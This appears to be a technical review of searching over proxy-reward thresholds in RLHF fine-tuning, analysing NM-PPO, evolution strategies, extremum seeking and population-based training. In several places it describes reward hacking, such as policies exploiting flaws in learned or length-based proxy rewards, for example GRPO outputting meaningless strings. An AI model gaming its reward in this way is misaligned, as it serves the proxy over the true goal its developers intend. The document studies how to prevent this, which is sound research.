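Suppose the guess m is 0.60, the standard deviations of the guess and the noise are both 0.05, and the first evaluation gives 0.70. The estimate at that threshold rises to 0.65, because half of the 0.10 difference is probably noise. The estimate also rises to 0.64 at a nearby threshold with a correlation of 0.8, and to 0.605 at a distant one with a correlation of 0.1.

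One common rule for choosing the next trial adds two standard deviations to each estimate and picks the threshold with the highest total. The totals are about 0.721 at the threshold already tried, 0.722 at the nearby one and 0.705 at the distant one, so the search tries the nearby threshold. Repeated trials in one area reduce the uncertainty there, which makes the rule more likely to pick an unexplored area and can move the search away from a peak that is not the highest.

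Nelder–Mead does not discount lucky scores in this way. But the results of Bayesian optimisation depend on the assumed noise and on how quickly correlation falls with distance, and fewer than ten evaluations give little information about either. If the developer assumes too little noise, the model will also favour points that scored well by luck. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest exploring Bayesian optimisation as an alternative for their threshold search, but did not test it.

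A simpler model is a parabola. If three equally spaced thresholds t − h, t and t + h score S₋, S₀ and S₊, the parabola through them peaks at

t + h(S₊ − S₋) / [2(2S₀ − S₋ − S₊)]

On the one-reward curve used earlier, the scores at thresholds of 0.42, 0.44 and 0.46 are 0.628, 0.668 and 0.692. Before the policy has gone past 0.46, the formula uses these scores to correctly predict a peak at 0.48. A single run passes through these thresholds on its way up, so the prediction doesn't require visiting any others.

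However, the prediction is very sensitive to small errors in the scores. If the middle score is 0.004 too low, the predicted peak moves to 0.52. If it is 0.008 too low, the three points lie on a straight line, which has no peak. Predictions improve greatly once the trials lie on both sides of the peak, but by then the search has passed it.

A developer could instead fit the reinforcement-learning curve of Gao and colleagues. Dividing their formula by d gives R/d = α − β log d, so R/d plotted against log d should be a straight line, and two exact scores would determine α and β. If α is 1 and β is 0.3, the peak is at d = 10.3. If the developer measures the score at d = 2 and d = 4, and the second score is 2% too high, the fitted peak is at d = 12.1, which overestimates the KL divergence at the peak by 37%.

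Gao and colleagues report that the fitted constants change smoothly with the size of the reward model, roughly as the logarithm of its parameter count, so they can predict the gold score a policy will attain. This prediction needs measurements from a family of reward models. It could supply a starting guess for α and β in a new run, which a few early scores could then correct.

### Choosing among the rules

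The table compares the cost of each rule for N proxy rewards.

| Rule | Evaluations | Growth with the number of rewards | Effect of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden-section search | 2 to start, then 1 per step | Handles one reward; several need repeated sweeps | One wrong comparison can exclude the peak for good |
| Nelder–Mead | N + 1 to start, then usually 1 or 2 per step | Larger simplex and more steps | A lucky score can trap the simplex |
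| Finite differences | 2N per step | Cost of a step proportional to N | Errors average out over many steps |
| Simultaneous perturbation | 2 per step | Cost of a step constant, but each slope is rougher | Errors average out over many steps |
| Bayesian optimisation | A few to start, then 1 per step | The space to explore grows quickly | The model discounts noise if its assumptions are sound |
| Parabola or quadratic surface | (N + 1)(N + 2)/2 for the first fit | 3, 6, 10 and 15 for one to four rewards | Severe when predicting beyond the trials |

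With two rewards, 12 evaluations are enough for one sweep of golden-section search, three steps of finite differences, six of simultaneous perturbation or five of Nelder–Mead. On the invented surface, those five Nelder–Mead steps reach a score of at least 0.69 if there is no noise and the method keeps the better of reflection and expansion. The slope methods suit searches with hundreds of cheap evaluations, and a developer who pays people to judge outputs will rarely have that many.

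For a single reward and precise evaluations, few methods do better than golden-section search. If the evaluations are noisy, a fitted model makes better use of them because every score contributes to the estimate. A quadratic surface fitted to 12 noisy scores near the peak may do nearly as well as a Gaussian process and is much simpler.

Each new threshold needs an inner loop of training as well as an evaluation. Moskovitz and colleagues chose a local hill-climbing method to limit the training needed between successive sets of thresholds. Bayesian optimisation may propose a threshold at the other end of the range, and golden-section search begins with trials spread across it. A developer could restrict either method to small moves, but the search would then need more evaluations.

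### Gradient-free training of the policy itself

A threshold search adjusts a handful of numbers while PPO trains the policy's weights. Some recent work instead uses gradient-free search to train the weights themselves, with evolution strategies that adjust billions of weights directly and use the proxy reward as their score.

An evolution strategy makes M copies of the model, adds random noise εₘ, scaled by σ, to the weights of each copy, and measures the copies' rewards. It converts the rewards to Zₘ, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the copies, and updates the weights by

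φ ← φ + (α/M) Σ Zₘεₘ

where α is a learning rate. Noise that came with a high reward therefore counts in its favour. MeZO, which Sadhika Malladi and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies Spall's simultaneous perturbation to the weights in a similar way. Neither method computes gradients, which saves a great deal of memory.

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters with only 30 copies per update. On a puzzle where the model must write an arithmetic expression with a given value, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 66.8% accuracy with evolution strategies and 55.1% with PPO. They also claim that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking.

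That claim rests on one task. Qiu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer briefly, rewarding it only for how close its answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. If the correct answer is "Red", any three characters earn the full reward. They compared the evolution strategy with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which is like PPO but judges each answer against others to the same prompt. With a KL penalty of zero or 0.01, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. The evolution strategy never did in four runs per setting, although it had no KL penalty. At similar rewards of about 0.92 and 0.91, its KL divergence was 0.81, compared with 1.59 for a GRPO setting that didn't produce such strings.

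Qiu and colleagues suggest that exploiting a proxy often depends on precisely tuned weights. An evolution strategy raises the average reward of a group of models with similar weights, so an exploit that works only with one exact set of weights adds little to that average. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs direct evidence. Averaging would not protect against a flaw that many of these models can exploit, such as a reward model's preference for long answers.

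*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that models trained with evolution strategies drifted several orders of magnitude further from the starting model than those trained with GRPO. Their KL divergence kept rising during training, and their performance on earlier tasks fell as it rose. GRPO had a KL penalty and the evolution strategy did not, which probably explains part of the difference. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) switches off GRPO's penalty to remove this imbalance and tracks KL divergence under both methods. The drift weakens the idea that evolution strategies stay close to the starting model without an explicit constraint, but it doesn't refute Qiu and colleagues' observation, because losing old skills is a different failure from exploiting a proxy.

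In principle, a developer could avoid the proxy by training the weights on evaluation scores. If each update scored 30 altered copies of the model, 1,000 updates would take 30,000 evaluations, while a threshold search might take a dozen. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) develops a version that needs only people's comparisons. It uses them to estimate how much better one policy is than a slightly altered one, then uses the difference to approximate a gradient. This leaves no learned reward model to exploit, but people have to keep supplying comparisons throughout training.

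## A Nelder-Mead search inside one training run

Moskovitz and colleagues' NM-PPO combines ξ-PPO, which holds a policy at chosen proxy scores, with the Nelder–Mead rule, which picks the next scores to try. On their dialogue task, it beat ordinary PPO with less than a fifth of the training steps, but the experiments do not show how much of that success came from the search.

### How the search runs

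With two proxy rewards, each trial is a pair of thresholds, one for intent and one for METEOR.

1. Measure the starting model's average intent and METEOR scores, and add random changes to them to get three pairs of thresholds. These form the first triangle.
2. Train the policy towards each pair in turn with ξ-PPO, and measure the evaluation score each time the policy arrives.
3. Rank the three pairs and use the Nelder–Mead moves to propose a replacement for the worst.
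4. Train towards the new pair, starting from the current policy, and evaluate again.
5. Update the triangle and return to stage 3, until the triangle settles or the training budget runs out.

Stage 4 makes this a single run. If the policy is at 0.44 for intent and 0.18 for METEOR, and the next pair is 0.45 and 0.195, training only has to raise the scores by the difference, whereas a separate run would have to raise them all the way from the starting model's scores.

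At the end, NM-PPO returns the best pair of thresholds in the triangle, which may not be the last pair it tried. By then the policy has changed, so a developer who wants the best policy as well as the best thresholds should save a checkpoint at every trial. Neither the pseudocode nor the implementation notes mention checkpoints.

### Starting near the untrained model

Moskovitz and colleagues call the choice of starting triangle crucial. When they drew the first thresholds at random from the whole range of possible scores, Nelder–Mead proposed pairs of thresholds that no policy could reach. Pairs close to the starting model's scores are probably feasible because the model already achieves those scores, and the first trials need little training.

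The drawback is that the search begins at the bottom of the slope, and the size of the triangle limits each step. If the three pairs are about 0.01 apart, a reflection moves the worst pair by less than 0.02, and the budget may run out before the search gets near the edge. A larger triangle climbs faster but is more likely to include a pair that the policy can't reach. The paper does not give the size of the random changes.

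### Scores for thresholds the policy never reached

Even with a sensible start, some proposals are too difficult for the policy to reach. Without a time limit, one of these often took up most of the run. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore capped each trial at one eighth of the total training steps. If the policy hasn't reached the proposal by then, they evaluate the policy as it is and continue the search.

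This keeps the run going, but it assigns a score to thresholds that the policy never reached. Suppose Nelder–Mead proposes thresholds of 0.52 for intent and 0.24 for METEOR. When the cap ends the trial, the policy has only reached 0.48 and 0.23, where its evaluation score is 0.70. The search records 0.70 for the pair (0.52, 0.24). If that is the highest score so far, that pair becomes the best corner of the triangle, and later steps move towards or past it.

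How much this matters depends on whether the developer wants a good policy or accurate thresholds. The policy does score 0.70, so a checkpoint saved at that moment is as good as its score indicates. But the thresholds are wrong as estimates of the edge. A developer who used them in a fresh run would train the policy past 0.48 and 0.23, and the earlier ξ-PPO test with both thresholds 10% too high suggests that this would reduce quality.

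One fix is to put the scores that the policy reached into the triangle, but if the two proxy rewards rise together during training, the reached pairs will lie almost on a line, and a flattened triangle can search only along that line. Another fix is to rank every capped pair last, so that the triangle shrinks back towards feasible thresholds, but this ignores a good result when the policy happened to stop somewhere useful.

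### Reusing scores within 5%

Nelder–Mead sometimes proposes a pair of thresholds close to one it has already tried. If both are within 5% of a pair that the policy reached earlier, NM-PPO reuses the old score instead of training the policy to return to that pair.

Reusing old scores for nearby points also limits how precisely the search can locate the edge. Suppose the policy has reached (0.46, 0.22) and Nelder–Mead then proposes the joint proxy point, (0.48, 0.23). Both numbers are within 5% of the earlier ones, so the search assigns the old score and never evaluates the better pair.

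The tolerance is large compared with the search region. Around (0.48, 0.23), it covers a rectangle 0.048 wide and 0.023 high. The plotted region runs from about 0.42 to 0.52 for intent and from 0.12 to 0.26 for METEOR, so a single evaluation decides the score for about 8% of that region. A lucky score therefore also counts for every other pair within the tolerance. As described, the rule covers only pairs that the policy reached, so the search can try a capped pair again later.

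### Acceptance tests that favour lower scores

Nelder and Mead designed their method to minimize a function, and the NM-PPO pseudocode also minimizes, even though a higher evaluation score is better. Moskovitz and colleagues published the pseudocode with these comparisons in their October 2023 preprint and left them unchanged in the ICLR version. Anyone implementing the method from the paper has to reverse them.

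In the table, S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the scores of the three pairs, ordered from best to worst. Sᵣ, Sₑ and S꜀ are the scores after reflection, expansion and contraction.

| Decision | Printed test | Test for a score to be maximised |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the reflected pair | S₁ ≤ Sᵣ < S₂ | S₁ ≥ Sᵣ > S₂ |
| Try an expansion | Sᵣ < S₀ | Sᵣ > S₁ |
| Keep the expanded pair | Sₑ < S₁ | Sₑ > Sᵣ |
| Keep the contracted pair | S꜀ < S₃ | S꜀ > S₃ |

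S₀ is presumably a misprint for S₁, because the simplex has no pair numbered zero. The corrected test for expansion also compares the expanded pair with the reflected one, as common versions of the method do.

A program that followed the printed tests and sorted the pairs with the lowest score first would search for the worst thresholds. Given scores of 0.66, 0.62 and 0.58, it would treat 0.58 as the best and try to replace the pair that scored 0.66. The simplest fix is to keep the tests and negate the evaluation score. The searches in the paper moved towards high scores, so the researchers' code almost certainly handles the direction correctly.

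The pseudocode also omits the trials needed after a shrinkage, returning to the sorting step without training or evaluating the pairs that have just moved. With two rewards, a shrinkage moves two pairs, and each needs a new trial unless the 5% rule supplies a score.

### How many trials fit into the run

Moskovitz and colleagues gave NM-PPO 256,000 training steps, twice the length of an ordinary run. Each trial is capped at one eighth of that, which is 32,000 steps, or 25 rounds of generating text and updating the policy. If every trial runs to the cap, the budget covers only eight trials, and the first triangle uses three of them, leaving five for the rest of the search.

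A Nelder–Mead iteration usually takes one or two trials, so five trials allow between two and five iterations. An iteration that ends in shrinkage can take four trials, which use 128,000 steps if they all run to the cap, as many as an entire ordinary run.

Eight trials can be enough on an easy surface. The Nelder–Mead example in the previous section used eight evaluations and, with the usual rule for expansions, came within 0.01 of the best possible score. But that example had no noise, its first triangle was fairly close to the peak, and every policy reached its thresholds.

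When trials finish early, the run can fit more of them. If the average trial took 16,000 steps, the run could fit 16. Small moves therefore help in two ways, because the policy is more likely to reach the thresholds and the search gets more trials.

### What one run saved

PPO with tuned weights and ξ-PPO with fixed thresholds each needed ten search runs of 128,000 steps, then a final run with the chosen settings.

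An ordinary run took 8 to 10 hours on one Nvidia A100 GPU, and an NM-PPO run took about 20. An ordinary run twice as long would take 16 to 20 hours, so the search added little time beyond the extra training.

| Procedure | Search runs | Steps including one final run | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with tuned weights | 10 | 1,408,000 | 88 to 110 hours |
| ξ-PPO with thresholds from ten runs | 10 | 1,408,000 | 88 to 110 hours |
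| ξ-PPO with thresholds from one run per reward (untested) | 2 | 384,000 | 24 to 30 hours |
| NM-PPO | None | 256,000 | About 20 hours |

On these figures, NM-PPO used 18% as many steps as either tested alternative. This saving depends on the number of search runs, as the third row shows. The proxy points came from ten runs, five random seeds for each of two experiments, but the pseudocode for that method requires only one run per reward. Moskovitz and colleagues did not test whether two runs would have found equally good thresholds. If so, NM-PPO would save only a third of the steps.

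The ten runs may also have needed fewer evaluations than the researchers used. By default, they evaluated each run 20 times, for a total of 200 evaluations. When they refitted the surface with only five evaluations per run, it kept its basic structure and its highest point stayed in the same region. Those 50 evaluations are still far more than the eight to 16 that NM-PPO might use, so the search has a larger advantage when each evaluation takes a lot of time or compute.

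A laboratory with many GPUs would save less time by using NM-PPO, because it can do separate runs in parallel. With ten GPUs, the search runs finish in 8 to 10 hours and the final run takes another 8 to 10. The total of 16 to 20 hours is no longer than the time for NM-PPO, whose trials must run one after another.

The accounting also leaves out some of the work of developing NM-PPO. Moskovitz and colleagues chose the starting triangle, the cap and the reuse rule after seeing what went wrong without them, and a developer with a different task may need practice runs to adjust these settings. The one-run search also relied on the ten single-reward runs, which set the scale of the evaluation score.

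### The scores it reached

Moskovitz and colleagues report that NM-PPO performed strongly. Its final evaluation score was higher than PPO's, but they do not claim that it beat ξ-PPO with thresholds from the ten runs. They plot the three methods' final scores without printing the numbers. The axis is marked from 0.64 to 0.72, so the scores differ by less than about 0.1.

The paper also lists each method's outputs for three prompts, with evaluation scores. NM-PPO scores 0.65 or 0.66, PPO scores 0.62 to 0.64, and ξ-PPO scores 0.65 to 0.70. Three prompts are too few to rank the methods. It is also unclear how the scores apply to single replies, because vocabulary size and maximum length describe a set of outputs.

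The replies show how little the evaluation score reflects good conversation. In one transcript, a doctor has just told a patient that an examination is necessary, and the patient speaks next. The ξ-PPO policy replies with a line that the doctor would say, "What is your condition? Do you have any fever?", and scores 0.70. The NM-PPO policy replies as the patient, "I don't feel good. I really dont feel good at all.", before trailing off, and scores 0.66.

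Moskovitz and colleagues drew two search paths on the fitted surface, one from the search that stopped at a local maximum and one from a search that reached the global maximum. They write that other runs also found the global maximum but don't say what proportion did.

The paths followed the fitted surface closely. This mildly supports the premise that a score depends on the threshold and not on the route, because the surface came from policies trained on one reward at a time with ordinary PPO. But the drawings show the thresholds the search proposed, which some policies may not have reached.

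The search can also miss good policies because it evaluates only at the end of each trial. To plot evaluation curves for three NM-PPO runs, the researchers measured the score more often than the search did. In one run, the policy passed through a region of high scores on its way to the next pair of thresholds, and the search missed it. When frequent evaluation is practical, a developer can avoid this loss by scoring the policy throughout the run and keeping the best checkpoint.

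Long runs can also become unstable. When Moskovitz and colleagues trained ξ-PPO with fixed thresholds for 384,000 steps, one of the three runs became unstable after roughly 256,000. Its METEOR score fell below the threshold and its evaluation score dropped. An NM-PPO run lasts about 256,000 steps, and its thresholds keep changing.

### A test with three rewards

The ICLR version adds a test with BLEU, a measure of word overlap, as a third proxy reward. The researchers used 15 runs to tune PPO's weights, then ran both methods with three seeds. NM-PPO again scored higher than PPO, and they say it used a third of the training steps.

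That fraction seems to count all of the final seeds. Three NM-PPO runs of 256,000 steps total 768,000 steps, while 15 tuning runs and three final runs of PPO total 2,304,000, three times as many. A developer who needed only one final policy would use 256,000 steps with NM-PPO and 2,048,000 with PPO, including tuning, a ratio of one to eight.

This is the only evidence that the search works with more than two rewards, and it is weaker than it looks because BLEU is one of the six metrics in the evaluation score. All of the policies therefore trained partly on the true objective. Raising BLEU directly raises the evaluation score, so a high BLEU threshold is less likely to do harm.

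The test also had no ξ-PPO runs with fixed thresholds. With two rewards, ξ-PPO had already beaten PPO without any search during the run, so NM-PPO could beat PPO because of its constraints alone.

### What random thresholds would have shown

Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that the region of threshold pairs a policy can reach is small in their task, so there is a moderate chance that the first triangle already contains a reasonable pair. They call for experiments with larger regions and more than two rewards.

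A control with random thresholds would measure how much this matters. It would draw threshold pairs at random from the same region, train the policy towards each in turn with ξ-PPO under the same cap and total budget, and keep the best one. If a tenth of the region scores nearly as well as the peak, the chance that at least one of eight random pairs lands there is 57%. If a fifth does, the chance is 83%.

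If random thresholds matched NM-PPO, its gains would be due to ξ-PPO and to keeping the best of several evaluated policies. If NM-PPO did clearly better, that would show that the Nelder–Mead moves help. They might help by choosing better threshold pairs or by choosing nearby pairs that the policy reaches sooner. Recording how many random trials hit the cap would help distinguish these explanations.

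The control would also correct for luck in picking the highest score. If each evaluation has an error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest of eight scores from equally good policies is about 0.014 too high on average. That error is substantial when the methods differ by a few hundredths, but it would affect the random search and NM-PPO equally.

Without any new training, Moskovitz and colleagues could compare the best score in each run's first triangle with the best score at the end. If the two are nearly the same, there was little improvement left to find after the first triangle.

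### Code and replications

Moskovitz and colleagues gave a talk on the work at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop, and ICLR published the paper in 2024, though peer reviewers rarely rerun experiments. The paper names a public repository, ConstrainedRL4LMs, with code for all of its methods. The code should show details that the paper leaves out, such as the size of the first triangle and how close a policy must come to a threshold to count as reaching it.

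As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication or extension of the threshold search. The closest work is the constrained PPO baseline of Dai and colleagues. They took its threshold from separate PPO runs, so their experiment tests the method NM-PPO uses to hold a policy at a threshold, but not the search NM-PPO uses to find one.

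## Why searching while the policy changes is harder

NM-PPO ranks thresholds by their evaluation scores, but each score comes from a policy that has trained for longer than the one before it. A later pair of thresholds may score higher because the extra training improved the policy, or lower because an earlier trial damaged it. The ranking is fair only under the third premise, that a policy's score depends on the current thresholds and not on how it was trained before.

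### Equal proxy scores, different policies

A search is path-dependent if policies that reach the same threshold by different routes get different evaluation scores. This can happen because policies with the same average proxy reward can differ in KL divergence, diversity and true quality.

Suppose the starting model answers a prompt with one of four replies, each 25% of the time. Their proxy scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The true rewards match these scores, except that the third reply exploits a flaw in the proxy and has a true reward of only 0.1. Both policies below meet a threshold of 0.6.

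| Policy | Chance of each reply | KL divergence | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 12%, 18%, 28%, 42% | 0.10 nats | 0.46 |
| Narrow | Always the third | 1.39 nats | 0.10 |

ξ-PPO looks for the policy closest to the starting model, which here is almost exactly the varied one. Only one set of output probabilities can be the closest that meets the thresholds, so the route would not matter if every trial trained until it found that policy. But an NM-PPO trial ends as soon as the policy reaches its thresholds or runs out of time.

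The most direct evidence of such differences comes from Dai and colleagues' constrained runs, in which the gold reward kept changing while the proxy reward stayed near its threshold. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) adds a weaker hint. In one pair of runs, the largest reward gain within the same range of KL divergence was 2.101 with GRPO and 0.918 with PPO. The PPO run may have reached a smaller divergence, so the gap does not prove that policies at equal divergence had different rewards.

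### How drift reverses a comparison

Suppose threshold A is better than threshold B, with a score of 0.60 against 0.58, but further training raises all scores by 0.03 between evaluations. A search that tries A and then B measures 0.60 and 0.61, and picks the wrong one. Trying them in the order A, B, B, A corrects this.

| Evaluation | Threshold | True score | Gain from extra training | Measured score |
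|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| 2 | B | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| 3 | B | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| 4 | A | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.69 |

The averages are 0.645 for A and 0.625 for B, so their difference is 0.02, the true value. A steady drift cancels out because each threshold has the same average position in the order.

The correction fails if the drift is not linear. If the first extra stretch of training adds 0.05 and later ones add nothing, the four scores are 0.60, 0.63, 0.63 and 0.65. B then averages 0.630 and A only 0.625. Such drift is realistic because gains from training usually shrink over time. The longer order A, B, B, A, B, A, A, B also cancels quadratic drift, and it ranks A first in this example, but it uses eight trials to compare two thresholds, which is NM-PPO's whole budget if every trial runs to its cap.

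No order of testing the thresholds helps if the drift depends on the thresholds themselves. If a period of training at B damages the policy, a later measurement of A includes that damage and makes A look worse than it is.

Drift also misleads Nelder–Mead. When scores drift upwards, the newest trials tend to look best, so the method keeps accepting moves whatever their direction. When scores drift downwards, new trials look worse than old ones, and the triangle shrinks around a pair whose score the current policy could no longer match. NM-PPO makes this worse by reusing old scores, which were measured on earlier policies.

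### Bringing a policy back from past the edge

A search has to go past the point where the proxy reward stops helping in order to find it, so it matters whether the policy can recover. Lowering the threshold reduces the average proxy reward and moves the policy back towards the starting model, but neither change reliably restores replies that the policy has stopped writing.

The narrow policy in the four-reply example could not recover, because it writes the same reply every time. No sample is better or worse than its average, so policy-gradient training gets no signal to change it. Real policies keep some variety, but rare replies return slowly. An NM-PPO trial generates at most 32,000 replies, so a kind of reply with a probability of one in a million has about a 3% chance of appearing. Making a common reply less likely doesn't help much either, because most of its probability goes to other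 common replies.

A policy can also keep using exploits after the developer lowers the threshold. Suppose ordinary replies score 0.4 on the proxy and exploits score 0.9. The policy could meet a threshold of 0.65 by using exploits half of the time, and a threshold of 0.5 by using them 20% of the time.

*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on variety and recovery. The researchers trained groups of models on tasks with automatically checked answers. In a group of 16, once the length of the answers had settled, accuracy rose as entropy fell, with a rank correlation of −0.71. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so the better policies were also less varied. This loss of variety did not visibly harm accuracy on puzzles. But in the dialogue task of Moskovitz and colleagues,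 half of the evaluation score measures diversity, so a policy that returns to an old threshold late in a run could score lower than it did the first time.

Xu and colleagues also gave eight models deliberately poor settings, including a learning rate twice the tuned value. With no intervention, accuracy rose, fell and never recovered, averaging 40.87% over the last fifth of training. When weak models could copy the weights of stronger ones, the average was 70.07%, even though the settings stayed the same. Letting the settings change as well raised it to 76.40%.

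Changing the settings without replacing the weights was less effective. On a mixture of mathematics, science, coding and other tasks, models averaged 52.19% when only their settings could change and 60.57% when weights could also be copied. The model that did worst on the validation questions reached 38.57% without copying and 60.85% with it.

A policy can sometimes recover without having its weights replaced. In *LLMZero*, Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on music theory in several phases. Stricter settings in the second phase lowered its validation accuracy from 70.0% to 67.2%, and looser ones in the third raised it to 83.0%. But the stricter settings had mainly held back learning, so there was probably little damage to undo.

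These experiments did not train a policy past the point where a learned reward model stops helping and then lower its threshold. A direct test would raise one policy's threshold 10% too high and then lower it again, keep another policy at the lower threshold for the same number of steps, and compare their evaluation scores, KL divergence and diversity. Until someone runs this test, the safe way to undo an overshoot is to return to a saved checkpoint.

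### Continuing or restarting

Starting every trial from the same checkpoint prevents damage from carrying over between trials, but it takes more training. Suppose the starting model's intent score is 0.42, a search tries thresholds of 0.44, 0.46, 0.48 and 0.47, and each change of 0.01 takes 2,000 training steps.

| Where each trial starts | Training steps |
|---|---|
| From the current policy | 14,000 |
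| From the starting model | 34,000 |
| From a checkpoint saved at 0.44 | 22,000 |

Starting trials from a checkpoint partway up the slope avoids much of the extra computation. The checkpoint should be well below the point where any of the proxy rewards is likely to stop helping, because every trial inherits the problems already present in the policy. Trials from one checkpoint can also run in parallel if the search proposes several thresholds at once.

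Restarting alone does not make the comparison completely fair. If each trial ends when its policy reaches the threshold, policies with higher thresholds get more training. Giving every trial the same number of steps fixes this and gives policies with lower thresholds time to settle. Runs will still differ by chance, as Deng and colleagues found when they repeated the same recipe, but using the same prompts in the same order should reduce these differences.

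For a model with 7 billion parameters, the weights take 14 gigabytes of storage at 16 bits each. The widely used Adam optimiser typically adds 84 gigabytes for a more precise copy of the weights and two running averages, which brings a full checkpoint to 98 gigabytes. Restarting requires only one such checkpoint, plus the best policy found so far. If the developer instead continues from the current policy, they have to save a full checkpoint for every trial to be able to return to any of them.

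In LLMZero, a language model reads the training curves, chooses a saved checkpoint and proposes new settings for the next phase. Repeating this builds a tree of partial runs that branch from many checkpoints. Fang and colleagues restore only the weights and reset the optimiser, so momentum from the old settings doesn't affect the new phase. They keep the checkpoints small by training LoRA adapters, which are small added matrices, instead of the whole model. Storage still grows with the depth of the tree and the number of steps.

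The best strategies changed the strength of the KL penalty in 12 of 13 transitions. On the music task, removing the ability to build on earlier phases lowered test accuracy from 82.2% to 72.8%. Branching can therefore produce better policies as well as fairer comparisons, although each figure comes from a single run of the search. The system also starts some branches from scratch in case the first run was poor. When the KL penalty was deliberately set badly, these fresh starts raised accuracy from 51.5% to 56.1%.

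However, LLMZero searches a tree of branches rather than a single run. Its searches used between 4,159 and 10,013 GPU-hours per task, even though it stopped 62% of the branches early. For a threshold search with about a dozen trials, one well-placed checkpoint is probably a better choice than a full tree.

### Waiting for the policy to settle

Control engineers face a similar problem. Extremum seeking adjusts a running machine to maximise a measured output without a model of it. *Exponential and Prescribed-Time Extremum Seeking with Unbiased Convergence* (2024) traces the method to the French inventor Maurice Leblanc in 1922. *An adaptive and energy-maximizing control of wave energy converters using extremum-seeking approach* (2020) describes a version that adds a small, regular wobble to a setting and checks whether the output rises and falls with it.

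For a threshold θ and a wobble of size a, the evaluation score is approximately

S(θ + a sin ωt) ≈ S(θ) + a S′(θ) sin ωt

Multiplying this by sin ωt and averaging over a full cycle gives aS′(θ)/2. The search moves θ up if the result is positive and down if it is negative. On the one-reward curve used earlier, the slope at an intent threshold of 0.44 is 1.6, so a wobble of a = 0.01 gives an average of 0.008 and the threshold should rise. Moving the threshold up and down repeatedly also helps separate its effect from drift, provided the scores drift little within one cycle.

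The method assumes that the machine settles much faster than the wobble moves. *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (2021) describes the machine as responding fastest, the wobble as slower, and the search for the best setting as slowest. In a threshold search, the policy is the machine. If the policy needs 5,000 training steps to settle after a small move, and each wobble cycle lasts ten times as long (50,000 steps), NM-PPO's 256,000 steps allow only five cycles.

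*Prescribed Time Dual-Mode Extremum Seeking Control* (2024) notes that this restriction limits performance in practice and points to variants that reduce its impact. Others cap the time needed to converge, but *Fixed-Time Extremum Seeking* (2019) finds that this cap grows without bound as the controller slows down to let the machine settle.

In 2000, Miroslav Krstić and Hsin-Hsiung Wang revived interest in the method by proving that it is stable near the best setting for a wide class of machines. Trollberg and Jacobsen (2018), in *Non-Uniqueness of Stationary Solutions in Extremum Seeking Control*, caution that such results can require assumptions too limiting for practical use. In a threshold search, the classical method would also repeatedly take the policy past the threshold, because it keeps oscillating around the best setting. A policy that has lost some of its variety may not return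 to its earlier state afterwards, even though a machine might.

### Comparing possible updates of one policy

*Fast Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning for Policy Gradient Methods* (Paul, Kurin and Whiteson, 2019) avoids drift by comparing settings at a single moment. Its method, HOOF (Hyperparameter Optimisation on the Fly), collects a batch of behaviour from the current policy and calculates the update that each candidate setting would produce. It uses the same batch to estimate how well each updated policy would do, then keeps the update with the highest estimate.

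The estimate reweights the observed returns:

J ≈ Σ wₖRₖ / Σ wₖ

Here Rₖ is the return from sample k, and wₖ is the sample's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the current one. Suppose a batch has one success, with return 1, and one failure, with return 0. If an update makes the success 1.2 times as likely and the failure 0.8 times as likely, the updated policy's estimated return is 0.6, up from 0.5.

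The estimate is reliable only if the updated policy stays close to the current one, so HOOF rejects candidates whose KL divergence from the current policy is too large. Training did not converge without this limit. On four simulated robot tasks, HOOF learned faster than training with the default settings. Matching it by trying combinations of two settings in separate runs could take more than ten times as much data.

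HOOF scores candidates by the training reward, which is the proxy here. A developer could instead use evaluation scores to choose how much weight each proxy reward gets, but would need a true score for every reply in the batch. The estimate of a candidate's score is also less reliable when replies are long. If an update makes each token of a 300-token reply 1% more likely, the whole reply becomes about 20 times as likely, and a few such replies can dominate the average.

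HOOF also tunes only settings that directly affect the next update. A threshold acts through the multipliers over many updates, so HOOF could not search for a threshold, though it could replace that search.

### Comparing several policies at the same stage

Population-based training deals with drift by comparing separate policies that have trained for the same amount of time. If extra training raises every score by 0.03, the ranking stays the same.

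In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) train several copies of a model in parallel with different settings. After enough training for the settings to have an effect, they replace the weights and settings of a copy that scores poorly with those of a better one, change the settings slightly and continue training. The score used to compare copies can differ from the training objective and doesn't need to be differentiable, so it could be an evaluation score.

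A toy example from the paper resembles the proxy problem. The true objective is 1.2 − (x² + y²), but training can only maximise 1.2 − (h₁x² + h₂y²), where h₁ and h₂ are settings. Two copies start at x = y = 0.9. One trains on x alone and the other on y alone, and each gets stuck with a true score of about 0.4. If the second copy takes the first one's weights and then trains on y, x and y both approach zero and the true score approaches 1.2, which neither copy's settings could achieve alone.

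Xu and colleagues adapted the method to language models. Their models train at different speeds, so they compare them at equal running time. After a change, a model must normally train for at least 40 minutes before changing again. They may also replace a weak model with a high-scoring checkpoint from earlier in the run, including one of its own.

They also tested whether the gains came only from finding good settings. They combined the final settings of a population into one fixed configuration and trained eight new models with it from the start. These models did better than models with the original settings but worse than the population. The final settings alone were not enough to match the population, though the new models lacked both the changes in settings during training and the repeated copying of successful models.

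Population-based training favours the members that currently score best, and *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) warns that this can lead to poor performance later. A threshold search has the same weakness. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a policy with thresholds 10% too low, and it was ahead early on but not at the end. Population-based training would copy that policy if the comparison were made too early.

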